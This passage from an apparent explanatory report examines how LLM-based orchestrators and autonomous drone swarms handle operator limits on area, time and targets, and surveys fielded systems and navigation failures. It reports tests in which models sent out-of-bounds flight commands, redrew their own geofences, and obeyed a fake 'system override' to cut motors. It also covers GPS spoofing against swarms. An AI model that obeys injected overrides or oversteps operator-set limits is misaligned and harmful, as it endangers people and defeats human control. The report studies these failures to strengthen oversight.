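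Evaluators tested the entries live and assessed operator workload and how well each entry could integrate different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov. As of 19 November 2026, the results were still unpublished. The department promised to release them when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, there are no public figures on how often an entry misread a limit.

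### Scout AI's Fury demonstration

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, showed its orchestrator Fury in a video in February 2026. A ground vehicle and several drones look for a target vehicle, and an explosive drone destroys it. The explanation of how this happened comes mostly from the company. In its press release, Scout AI (2026) claims that:

- Fury drew up a plan from the commander's stated intent and submitted it for approval before acting.
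- It gave each vehicle its task in natural language and redirected the others when one drone identified the target.
- It enforces limits on timing, priorities and "operational authorities" by issuing updated intent to the vehicles.
- Nobody scripted the run or steered the vehicles by hand, and a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision".

The release mentions approval of the plan but not of each attack, so it would also be consistent with having a person on the loop. Updating the vehicle's intent is a weaker way to enforce limits than blocking a forbidden movement, because the vehicle's software still has to interpret the update correctly.

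TechSpot adds that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth that size on the vehicles. These smaller models issued their own sub-commands. A limit in the commander's order therefore has to be preserved twice, first when the large model turns the order into an overall plan and again when the smaller models turn each vehicle's task into movements.

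### "Search north of the river until dusk"

Suppose an operator gives an orchestrator this order. A drone cannot check its position against "north of the river", so the model has to produce a list of coordinates, and that takes several choices:

- Which river? The map may show a main river, a tributary and a canal.
- Which line? Some maps store a river as a line down the middle, others as the area between its banks. On a river 80 metres wide, this moves the boundary by 40 metres.
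- What does "north" mean at a bend? A farm on the north bank can lie further south than a stretch of the same river a kilometre away. It is inside the area if the boundary follows the bank, but outside if the model draws a straight line along the river's northernmost point.
- Where are the other three sides? The order gives only a southern edge, so the model has to invent the rest or leave the area open.
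- What has to stay inside? This could be the drone, the ground its camera covers, or anything it may attack.

The model has to make similar choices to interpret "dusk". Civil, nautical and astronomical dusk come when the sun is 6, 12 and 18 degrees below the horizon. At 50 degrees north around the March equinox, that is roughly 32, 70 and 110 minutes after sunset, so if the sun sets at 18:20, the search could end at 18:52, 19:30 or 20:10. The model also has to use the sunset time for the search area rather than the operator's base, convert it to the time zone of the drone's clock, and determine whether the drones should stop searching at dusk or have returned by then.

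Studies of map tasks suggest that models would often get part of this wrong. *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning* (2025) tested how models convert everyday phrases into formal map relations, where the right answer can depend on context. A town "along" a river, for example, may have the river running through it, which puts half the town north of the river. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a set of mapping tasks from practitioners, the best of six models was fully correct on 32.7% of tasks. The models did better on shapes alone, scoring 0.76 to 0.89, where 1 means nothing is missing or extra. Failed runs usually still recovered much of the intended result. This can be a problem for a strike area, because an operator can easily overlook a boundary that is almost right.

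Models also calculate poorly with coordinates. In *From Symbolic to Geometric* (2026), the open-source models failed most spatial tasks, especially estimating area and distance, when they received the coordinates as text. An orchestrator should therefore leave geometry to mapping software and use the model only to identify which river the operator means.

### How the limits can get lost in translation

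Many researchers have the model write the order in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must hold and when, because a conventional planner can then enforce it exactly. If the drones launch at 16:52 and dusk is 18:52, part of the river order becomes

$$G_{[0,\,7200]}\,(p \in A)$$

where $G$ means "always", the numbers are seconds after launch, $p$ is the drone's position and $A$ is the search area. This formula keeps the drone north of the river for two hours. After that it no longer restricts anything, so the drone could cross the river at 18:53 and carry on searching. The order needs a second formula:

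$$G_{[7200,\,H]}\,\neg\,\text{search}$$

Here $\neg$ means "not" and $H$ is the end of the planned period. A translation that omits this line looks reasonable but doesn't include the time limit.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often translated requirements correctly, but several reversed the if-then in one requirement. The same error in the river order would turn "if a drone is searching, it is before dusk" into "if it is before dusk, a drone is searching", which requires searching until dusk and allows it all night. *ReasonSTL* (2026) reports a subtler error: the model moved a condition outside the "always" that should have governed it. A rule that a drone must not start an attack while its radio is silent could then apply only at the moment of launch.

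Training greatly improves a model's accuracy. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and tested it on 4,000 others. It produced exactly the right formula for 98.0% of them, compared with 45.2% for the same model without the training. Because the model was so small, the 45.2% is weak evidence of how large models would do without training. Even the trained model got one order in fifty wrong. The example missions also referred to regions that someone had already marked on the map, so the model did not have to locate features such as rivers itself.

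Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, describe a system that builds the formula by answering a series of questions with preset answers instead of generating free text. It matched or beat the best models that can run locally, and used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. The system can still choose the wrong answer, but the preset answers prevent it from inventing an operator that does not exist.

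Even a correct time limit can fail if the language model has to keep the time. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a simulated drone steady for "about ten seconds". Only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that, and the holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock and no command for waiting, so they could let time pass only by making further requests. Operators can avoid this by having the model calculate the end time once, such as 18:52, and using an ordinary timer to enforce it.

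### Revised plans and workarounds

A limit can also be lost after the model has translated it correctly. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone planner that builds a new prompt each time it replans, using the original order, the drone's current state and a short history. This keeps the model from planning with outdated facts. But if the system stores "until dusk" only in words, the model has to interpret it again each time, and may change the end time from 18:52 to 19:30 halfway through the mission.

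Some systems deliberately change limits when no plan can satisfy all of them. In the system by Ping and colleagues, a solver identifies which requirements conflict. A language model then chooses whether to loosen the time or the place, and the solver calculates by how much. In one simulation, an operator ordered a drone to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle made this impossible. The system extended the deadline to 30 seconds and went straight back to planning. It never loosens obstacle avoidance or no-fly zones, because its designers did not let the model change them.

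This is a sensible design for a delivery drone. In the river mission, a headwind could prevent the drones from searching the whole area by 18:52, and the same procedure could then extend the search past that time. An operator who wants dusk to be a hard limit would have to put it in the same protected group as the no-fly zones.

Obstacles can also lead the model to break a limit. Suppose power lines block the way along the north bank while the air over the south bank is clear. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, which draws on Scout AI's material, presents Fury's ability to "devise workarounds" for obstacles its code does not cover as an advantage. The obvious workaround is to cross the river. If "north of the river" is only part of the model's instructions, the model may give it less weight than finishing the search.

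Ramos Silva and Burke told models to fly a drone 50 kilometres away, far beyond the permitted area. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 they sent the command, and a separate geofence on the server blocked it every time. The models could also set their own geofences, so they could make the limits too loose or too tight. In another test, one model flew a drone to a hospital, drew a new geofence around the hospital and then could not bring the drone home, because every route back crossed the new boundary.

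### Should operators give orders in plain language?

The main argument for these interfaces is that they save operators time. Breaking Defense points out that most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress, and that troops want their hands on a weapon rather than a keyboard. Plain language also lets operators state conditions that no menu offers, such as keeping a camera on the village road during an attack.

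Supporters can add that people also make mistakes when they turn words into coordinates. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025), models that located old properties from written descriptions matched or beat a trained map analyst, whose estimates were off by 71.4 kilometres on average. But old land records are much vaguer than a military order, and they aren't used to launch weapons.

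The case against rests on ambiguity and on output that varies from run to run. GPT-5.2 completed the star formation in six of ten runs that began identically, with the model's output the only source of variation. Settings that an operator may never see also affect a model's behavior. When Ramos Silva and Burke sent a fake "system override" telling models to cut the motors, Grok 4.20 did so in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and in none with it on. An operator who has used an orchestrator safely ten times therefore cannot assume that it will treat the same sentence the same way after an update.

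Much of the ambiguity can be dealt with before launch if the orchestrator shows the operator the limits it has produced and marks what it added. For the river order, the screen could show a map with this list:

| Operator's words | Limit the drones will enforce | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| "north of the river" | Southern edge along the north bank | Choice of river and bank |
| (nothing) | Northern edge 5 km from the river, sides 8 km apart | All three edges |
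| "until dusk" | Search ends at 18:52 local time | Civil dusk; return flight comes afterwards |
| "search" | No attacks | Reading of "search" as observation only |

*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planner for spacecraft, instructs its language model to leave blank whatever the operator did not specify. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) uses the model only to extract information from the order, and the pilot supplies missing details in conversation, such as how many drones are available. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), the operator sees a summary, the model's reasoning and the code, and must confirm before anything runs. An operator can still approve a wrong boundary, particularly in a hurry, so the paper goes too far in claiming that this completely removes the risk of errors introduced by the model.

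However, confirmation catches an error that automatic checks miss. A planner can prove that a route satisfies the formula, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that the proof depends on the model's translation of the order. If the model picked the wrong river, the drones will reliably stay north of that river, and only someone who knows which river the operator meant can see the mistake.

The orchestrator should then store the approved coordinates and clock time outside the language model, so that replanning cannot alter them. The operator would have to approve any change. If jamming has cut the link, the drones would have to keep the old limits and stop at 18:52, even if part of the area is still unsearched.

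## What have fielded and tested systems done on their own?

In most of the coordinated systems that armed forces have used or tested in public, a person picked the target or approved the attack, and software handled the flying, the timing and the division of work. Planning software could in principle also choose targets and rearrange an attack without human approval. The clearest example of a weapon that picks its own targets is the Harpy, a single loitering munition that is nearly forty years old.

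Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell these systems. Some of their claims became stronger as news sites copied them from one another, so the original source of each claim matters.

### Harpy and Harop

A crew fires the Harpy from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours, according to an article by James Vincent of The Verge that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross case study. The crew chooses the area, and the enemy in effect determines the target by switching on a radar. The manufacturer, IAI, calls the Harpy "an autonomous weapon for all weather".

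After launch, the weapon selects only which radar to attack and when to dive. Its sensor responds only to radar signals, which limits the type of target. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar in a backpack. This limit is harder to get wrong than a label in a menu, but the signal does not show what is next to the transmitter, and that can change over nine hours.

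With the camera-guided Harop, the target can still change after launch, but only because the operator has seen a better one.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using image recognition. It became famous because of two sentences in a 548-page report that a United Nations panel of experts issued in March 2021.

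The panel described a March 2020 offensive in which forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government drove troops commanded by Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. It wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, had pursued supply convoys and retreating troops and attacked them from a distance, as had other loitering munitions. It added that the programming of the autonomous systems let them attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

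The "or" in the first sentence leaves open whether ordinary remotely piloted aircraft carried out the attacks. The second sentence describes how people had set up the weapons, not what the weapons did on a particular day. A drone can also complete its final dive without a radio link after an operator has chosen the target. The word "find" suggests that the panel meant a weapon that also searches for its own target, but neither sentence describes an attack in which a weapon did so.

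The report also does not establish that an autonomous drone killed anyone. Vincent took a later sentence about "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. The sentence more likely refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems, because it goes on to mention using "these" in a passive optical mode to avoid jamming.

Experts disagreed about what had happened. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that drones with machine learning took part in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that nobody knew whether it had been. He also pointed out that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

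Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied its drone had attacked autonomously. The company's promotional videos show an operator choosing the target, but its product description advertises on-board machine learning for use against vehicles and people. A manufacturer also does not necessarily know how its customers use a weapon.

The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), thinks the debate about a possible first autonomous killing is misguided. He asks instead whether commanders kept the drones to places without civilians, and whether the software could recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. The panel's account supports the claim that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and could attack without a link to an operator, but it doesn't answer either question, and it gives no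 area, time window or list of target types against which anyone could check an attack.

### Coordinated drones in Gaza and Ukraine

Israel's armed forces used the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, according to an Economist article that The Straits Times reprinted. The drones helped to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated with one another. They may have divided the search among themselves, or several pilots may have worked from a shared map. The article also does not specify who chose the targets.

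Russia's V2U drones line up by wing colour. The Straits Times reports that if a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may move ahead of its place in the line, and its followers may move with it.

Suppose a red, an orange, a yellow and a green drone are assigned, in that order, to four targets ranked from 1 to 4. Orange flies through smoke and loses sight of red. If its software treats red as lost, orange takes target 1. Yellow follows orange and moves up to target 2, and green moves up to target 3. Two drones now attack target 1 and none attacks target 4. All the targets are still permitted, so a limit on target types would not prevent the error. The error would break a limit of one drone per target. It is also unclear whether people or software rank the targets.

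Pasika, a Ukrainian system made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, can change its drones' flight paths, but the operator still picks the targets and orders the strike. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud says it has stopped massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones.

Swarmer's software gives the drones more freedom. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes one operator controlling a scout and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically. A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times told the newspaper, "You set the target and they do the rest." The drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when, so the operator knows the target but not exactly when they will strike.

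The Straits Times dates Swarmer's first reported success to September 2025. This is probably the date of the report rather than of the attack, because the Journal's article of 2 September described use over most of a year. Swarmer says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but those tests do not show how the larger swarms would behave in combat.

### Auterion's last 200 metres

Auterion, an American drone software company, demonstrated five quadcopters on a Maryland farm in 2026. A Bloomberg reporter watched, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) gives a Ukrainian translation of the 14 August article.

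The five drones took off from a cornfield and formed a V. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's image of a Cold War tank, marked a different patch of pixels on it for each drone, and pressed a button. The drones then steered themselves through terminal guidance, the last phase of an attack on a locked target. They flew 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk charges instead of explosives. They would have followed the tank if it had moved. RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same article, gives the same distance and also says that the operator chose the target.

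The software therefore chose the path but not the target. The marked pixels limited each drone more tightly than an area or a target type would have, because a drone free to attack any tank in the field could have turned towards a second one.

Auterion tested a drone swarm with live explosives in Florida on 13 January 2026. One operator sent three drones against three separate targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which is based on the company's press release. The targets were inflatable tanks. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance between the drones, and terminal guidance. The Pentagon published a video of the test.

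Larger groups have also flown, according to Auterion announcements reported by Janes. One was a 20-drone swarm at an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. Another, demonstrated in Munich the following month, combined eight short-range loitering munitions with two fixed-wing aircraft.

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that if the swarm loses a drone, another takes over its target. The Straits Times suggested in March 2026 that this function might already be in use in Ukraine. The Bloomberg article contradicts this, at least for Auterion, reporting that the company's drones there attack autonomously but one at a time.

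Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helped identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he could not comment. Meier also said that a human commander still checks every target the software finds before a drone strikes, although the technology could already work without this check.

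### Did Shield AI's drones reassign targets?

In June 2026 a Ukrainian news site reported that AI had redistributed targets among drones in mid-air without human involvement. That claim appears to have been introduced when the story was retold. If accurate, it would be the clearest public case of a swarm changing its own targets.

InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) came from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which drew on Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. Defence Blog reported that the software adapted the flight paths and re-coordinated the formation. It mentioned redistributing tasks without human intervention only in a general remark about what makes a drone useful. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) describes the same flight and also reports path changes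 but no reassignment of targets.

Shield AI, the American company behind the software, makes a narrower claim in *Powered by Hivemind*. In Oklahoma, its V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, flew with several Hornets, strike drones from the European company Destinus. The software coordinated the Hornets so that they could approach operator-defined targets from several directions at once. During the flight, a Hornet received a new target location from the V-BAT and planned a low route to it, accounting for threats that appeared on the way. The operator decided whether to attack.

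The Hornet changed its route after its target had changed. The V-BAT served as both a scout and a radio relay, so the new location may have come from the operator through the relay or from the V-BAT's own observations. Even in the second case, the operator would have had to order the attack.

The company then tested a full mission in Segovia, Spain. In a press release of 15 June, Shield AI (2026) reported target updates during the flight and a final dive "on operator command". Elsewhere the company describes the operator as "on the loop", but if the drone could not dive without a command, the operator was in the loop for the attack.

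An earlier flight is more informative about operator-set limits. Shield AI (2026) announced in March that a Hornet had rerouted around geofenced areas that people changed during the flight. An operator could use this to close off a village after spotting civilians there. The same function could open an area that was closed at launch, so it matters who may send such a change. The announcement gives no figures for how quickly the drone reacted or how close it came to the new boundaries.

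### The British trial with eight drones

British companies developed a swarm of eight quadcopters within four months and tested it in Wales. The Telegraph first reported this, and the Ukrainian site izvestia.kiev.ua relayed the report.

Two scout drones flew ahead and searched the ground, while the other six tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column. After a human operator gave permission, the swarm carried out a simulated bombing. The developers insist that the software may find and follow a target but only the operator may authorise an attack. Applied Intuition, one of the companies involved, had completed more than 200 test flights and was waiting for the defence ministry to decide on further funding.

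So the software proposed the targets, a larger role than it had in Auterion's demonstration. How much the operator controlled depends on what each approval covered. An operator who approves each vehicle in a column separately can exclude an ambulance. If one approval covers the whole column, the operator has to notice the ambulance before approving and may then have to call off the entire attack. The published account does not make clear which kind of approval the operator gave.

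### The Swedish drone that picked its target

In the Swedish demonstration, a single drone operated within a map that people had drawn and chose its own target. The demonstration drew attention in September 2026, but the flight took place in January, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). The whole mission took less than 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites an Ars Technica story and a video by Scaleout, the company that supplied the AI.

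Tom's Hardware notes that the drone did not need communication to complete its mission, but Amir adds that it kept its radio link throughout. The flight therefore did not test what would happen if the enemy cut the link, or if the drone chose the wrong vehicle after the standby pilot lost contact.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) uses a test at Karlskoga in Sweden to explain how such a system works. Tom's Hardware treats this flight as separate from the other demonstration, and the target types support that reading. Scaleout lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, whereas the drone in the other demonstration attacked an armoured engineering vehicle.

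The drone's software works in a cycle:

1. It detects vehicles in the camera picture and gives each a label and a confidence score.
2. It estimates where each vehicle stands.
3. It ranks the vehicles by criteria that people can configure for each mission, and selects the highest.
4. If it loses sight of the selected vehicle, it flies to the last known position and searches there.
5. When it finds the vehicle again, it steers towards it, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second.

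If a higher-ranked vehicle comes into view during the mission, the drone can switch its target to that vehicle without asking the operator. The switch is based on ranking criteria that people set beforehand.

To estimate distance without a depth sensor, the software compares a vehicle's known size with its size in the picture:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{f \times H}{h}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels, $H$ is the real height of the vehicle and $h$ is its height in the picture in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 2 metres tall appears 20 pixels high at 100 metres. If the software mistakes it for a type that is 3 metres tall, it calculates a distance of 150 metres. Misidentifying the type of vehicle can therefore lead the software to place it inside the permitted area when it is outside.

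Scaleout reduces errors by averaging estimates from many pictures, giving more weight to those with high confidence. Estimates from single pictures were off by 0.5 to 5%, and the combined estimate came within 1 to 2 metres of the true position. But averaging helps mainly with errors that vary from picture to picture. If the software mislabels the vehicle the same way each time, averaging won't correct the label.

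Scaleout says nobody was in the loop while the drone pursued its target. The drone could share its detections with other drones, but the company says the next step is swarms that divide a search and hand over targets.

### How much is independently documented?

Auterion's Maryland demonstration is the best independently documented of the coordinated attacks, because a journalist saw the operator mark the targets and press the button. But the company arranged the event, which used a single tank in an open field. The Pentagon's video of the Florida test is evidence that the drones hit their targets, but it cannot establish which decisions the software made.

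Soldiers who use Pasika and Swarmer have given testimony about them. This is better evidence of use in combat than a press release, though a soldier who is pleased with a weapon may not know how often it fails in other units. The account of Shield AI's tests comes from the company itself. In the Swedish case, Amir notes that the press release from BAE Systems, which supplied the drone, does not mention the strike.

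None of these accounts includes both the limits the operator entered and a log of what the drones then did. Without both, an outsider cannot check whether the drones stayed within those limits. Kallenborn similarly said of Libya that, from the outside, a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one that a person is flying.

### Has a swarm broken its operator's limits?

No public account of these systems shows a swarm carrying out an attack outside limits its operator had set. The closest case comes from a June 2026 test in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme, where drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian vehicles parked outside the area set for the operation. Human commanders rejected the proposals, an unnamed defence official told Bloomberg, according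 to InternetUA.

The official believes that the drones reverted to earlier training, which had taught them to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. That would explain why they mistook the pickups for military vehicles, but not why they proposed targets outside the area. A hard limit on location would have kept the pickups off the list even if they looked like military vehicles. The companies may not have applied the boundary to proposed targets, or the drones may have miscalculated the pickups' location.

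The drones did not break a limit on attacks, because no attack took place. The official described the commanders as "on the loop", but they had to confirm the targets, which protected the pickups. If the drones had been allowed to proceed unless someone objected, a commander would have had to notice the error in time.

Other known failures also leave it unclear whether drones have exceeded their operators' limits. V2U drones sometimes depart from their planned order, but it is unknown whether their operators set that order as a limit. The Golden Horde bombs hit a fallback location that people had chosen. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian drone that killed three people missed its target, and the limits its operators had set are not public.

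The lack of a proven violation is weak evidence that these systems stay within their limits. Armed forces rarely publish the limits they set, so an attack outside them could be mistaken for an ordinary error or a deliberate strike. In most of the cases above, a person also chose or approved the target, so the software had little opportunity to attack the wrong one. These cases therefore don't show whether swarms that choose their own targets would stay within their limits.

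### The systems compared

| System | Who chose the target | What could change after launch | Known limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The weapon, among active radars | Which radar, and when | Launch area, radar signals only, nine hours of flight | The Verge, in Rešlová |
| Harop | Operator | Target, if the operator picks another | About six hours of flight | General descriptions of the weapon |
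| Kargu-2, Libya | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | UN panel, in Rešlová; maker's denial in Shephard Media |
| Israeli drones, Gaza | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The Straits Times |
| V2U | Unclear who ranks the targets | Which drone takes which target | Order of priority | The Straits Times |
| Pasika | Operator | Flight path | Set area, strike only on order | Maker and a soldier, in The Straits Times |
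| Swarmer | Operator | Order and moment of attack | Target set by the operator | Ukrainian officer, in The Wall Street Journal |
| Auterion, Maryland | Operator | Flight path, following the target | One marked part of the tank per drone | Bloomberg reporter, via InternetUA |
| Swarm Forge, June trial | Software proposed, people rejected | Proposed targets | Set area, military vehicles only | Unnamed official, via InternetUA |
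| Shield AI and Destinus | Operator | Route, target location, geofences | Geofences, dive only on command | Shield AI |
| British trial | Software found targets, operator approved | Unclear | Attack only with approval | The Telegraph, via izvestia.kiev.ua |
| Swedish drone | Software | Probably the target, if a higher-ranked one appeared | Human-drawn map, mission settings, standby pilot | Tom's Hardware and Amir |

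## Why might a limit on location fail?

A limit on location only works if the drone can determine where it and its target are. The Swarm Forge drones that proposed attacking civilian pickups outside their area may have miscalculated where the pickups were.

### How a geofence works

To apply a geofence, the drone's software repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The software estimates the drone's position from its sensors.
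2. It compares this estimate with the stored boundary. One common method draws an imaginary line from the drone in any direction and counts how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means that the drone is inside.
3. It calculates the distance to the nearest edge and, in some designs, the time the drone would take to get there.
4. If the distance or the time is too short, it makes the drone slow down, turn back, hover or land.

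An example program in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) has separate thresholds for distance and time. Both are useful because a drone 100 metres from the edge would reach it in 20 seconds at 5 metres per second, but in two seconds at 50 metres per second.

*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a square fence defined by four GPS coordinates. As the drone approaches the edge, the software reduces its speed and altitude so that both reach zero at the boundary. This worked for starting speeds from 5 to 50 metres per second. But the drone stops where it calculates the boundary to be, so if it calculates that it is 80 metres further inside the fence than it really is, it will stop 80 metres outside.

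A geofence can be no more accurate than the drone's estimate of its own position. In a case study in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a reconnaissance aircraft briefly crossed its fence several times, and the paper gives a flawed position estimate as a possible reason.

The stored boundary can also be wrong. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes that a no-fly zone larger than the site it protects keeps drones out of places where they may legitimately fly. For a no-strike zone, a boundary that is too small is more dangerous. If someone uses an old map to draw the boundary around a village, the newest houses may lie outside it.

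### How navigation goes wrong

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts those times into distances, and uses the distances to calculate its position. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to a distance. Signals that bounce off buildings or hillsides arrive late, and a receiver that can pick up only a few satellites has less information to correct the error.

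Interference can cause much larger errors. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver has no position to report. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver reports the wrong position. Jamming is easier for the drone to detect, because a spoofed receiver may report high accuracy while the geofence keeps indicating that the drone is inside its area. Interference is now routine in some regions. In April 2026, the Finnish communications agency Traficom reported that aircraft over southern and central Finland were encountering it around the clock (*Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, 2026).

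Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation. The software adds up the acceleration to get the velocity, then adds up the velocity to get the distance travelled. Any error in the acceleration is therefore added up twice. If the error is constant, the position error is

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

where $b$ is the acceleration error and $t$ is the time since the last correction. With an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten, if nothing corrects it. Ten times as long means a hundred times the error. A small fault is enough to cause this. If the software misjudges the drone's tilt by 0.06 degrees, it mistakes about 0.01 m/s² of gravity for sideways acceleration.

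Camera-based navigation works in two main ways. The drone can match what it sees with stored satellite images, which gives it a position on the map. Or it can track how the ground moves from one picture to the next, which tells it only how far it has moved, so errors build up here too. If these errors amount to 1% of the distance flown, a drone travelling at 30 metres per second will be 180 metres off after ten minutes, a tenth of the inertial error in the example above.

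Matching pictures to a map stops the error from growing, but it needs light and recognisable ground. The valley mission starts at 05:30, when it may be too dark for an ordinary camera. Fog, snow, water and large uniform fields can also make the matching fail, and shelling or a flood can make the stored images outdated. If the software confuses one village with another, the error can jump by kilometres.

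Most drones combine several positioning methods. Satellite positions correct the inertial estimate, which covers short gaps in satellite reception. The methods can also be used to check one another. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* suggests comparing the speed reported by the satellite receiver with the speed calculated from the accelerometer. A large difference shows that at least one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

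### How wide the safety margin has to be

If a drone's position may be wrong by 450 metres, it has to stay at least 450 metres inside the boundary on its own map to be sure of staying inside the real one. In the valley mission, the strike area measures 6 by 4 kilometres. If the drones lose satellite reception and have only inertial navigation with the acceleration error above, the usable area shrinks as follows:

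| Time without correction | Position error | Strike area left, before subtracting the village |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 m | 24 km² |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 23.6 km² |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 15.8 km² |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 1 km² |
| 45 minutes | 36,450 m | None |

After about ten and a half minutes, the margins from the northern and southern edges meet in the middle, and a strike aimed at any point in the rectangle could land outside it, but the time window lasts 45 minutes. A sensor ten times more accurate would not solve this, because its error would still reach 3.6 kilometres by the end of the window.

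The margin for error around a no-strike zone has to extend outwards. If the error could be 450 metres, the circle around the village grows from a radius of 500 metres to 950, and its area more than triples.

A flight boundary needs extra room because a drone takes time to react and turn. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. At 30 metres per second, banked at 30 degrees, its turning radius is about 160 metres. If it is heading straight for the boundary and takes one second to react, it will get about 190 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the boundary.

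Designers may also want to leave time for a decision. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) calculates the buffer this requires by multiplying the drone's top speed by the time allowed. At 128.6 metres per second, 20 seconds requires a buffer of 2,572 metres, while the same time would require 600 metres in the valley.

These calculations assume a known maximum error, but manufacturers usually state accuracy as a probability. Suppose each drone's measured position is within 10 metres of its true position 95% of the time. For twelve drones with independent errors, the chance that at least one is off by more than 10 metres at a given moment is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A margin adequate for one drone may therefore be too narrow for a swarm.

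### How one drone's error can mislead the others

Suppose the lead drone is on its route but calculates that it is 400 metres east of it. It will fly 400 metres west, and drones that follow it by sight, as the Russian V2U drones do, will go west with it. Drones that rely on the positions it transmits may misjudge their distance from it and swerve or collide with it, because it will report that it is on the route when it is not.

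*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* tested whether such an error in one drone's position could make other drones crash. It simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones flying past an obstacle, using two common methods of coordination and 100 missions for each setting. A search program looked in each mission for an error of 5 or 10 metres that would cause such a crash, and found one in 60.2% of missions on average with one method and 86.5% with the other. Larger swarms were more vulnerable, probably because they were more crowded.

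The program was searching for harmful errors, so these percentages don't measure the odds that a random fault will cause a crash. The simulation also left out wind and sensor noise. Still, the errors were no larger than those of ordinary satellite navigation. The drone with the wrong position was not the one that crashed, so an investigator who examined only the wreckage could easily miss the cause.

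The study counted collisions rather than boundary crossings. A drone that checks its own correct position against a hard geofence should turn back even if its neighbours are pulling it over the line. But this protection fails if the whole swarm has the same position error. If twelve drones have independent errors, typically of 100 metres, averaging their positions reduces the typical error to about 29 metres. If the same false signal puts all twelve off by 100 metres in the same direction, the average is also off by 100 metres. Comparing the drones' positions does not expose the error either, because they are all shifted equally.

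A position error can also spread from one drone to another through a target report. Suppose a scout in the valley estimates its own position 400 metres too far south. It detects a launcher 300 metres north of the strike area and reports it as 100 metres inside. Even a munition that has a perfectly accurate fix on its own position then accepts the target, because the reported coordinates are permitted. To catch the error, the munition would have to locate the launcher with its own sensors before it dives.

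### Where a drone flies, searches and strikes

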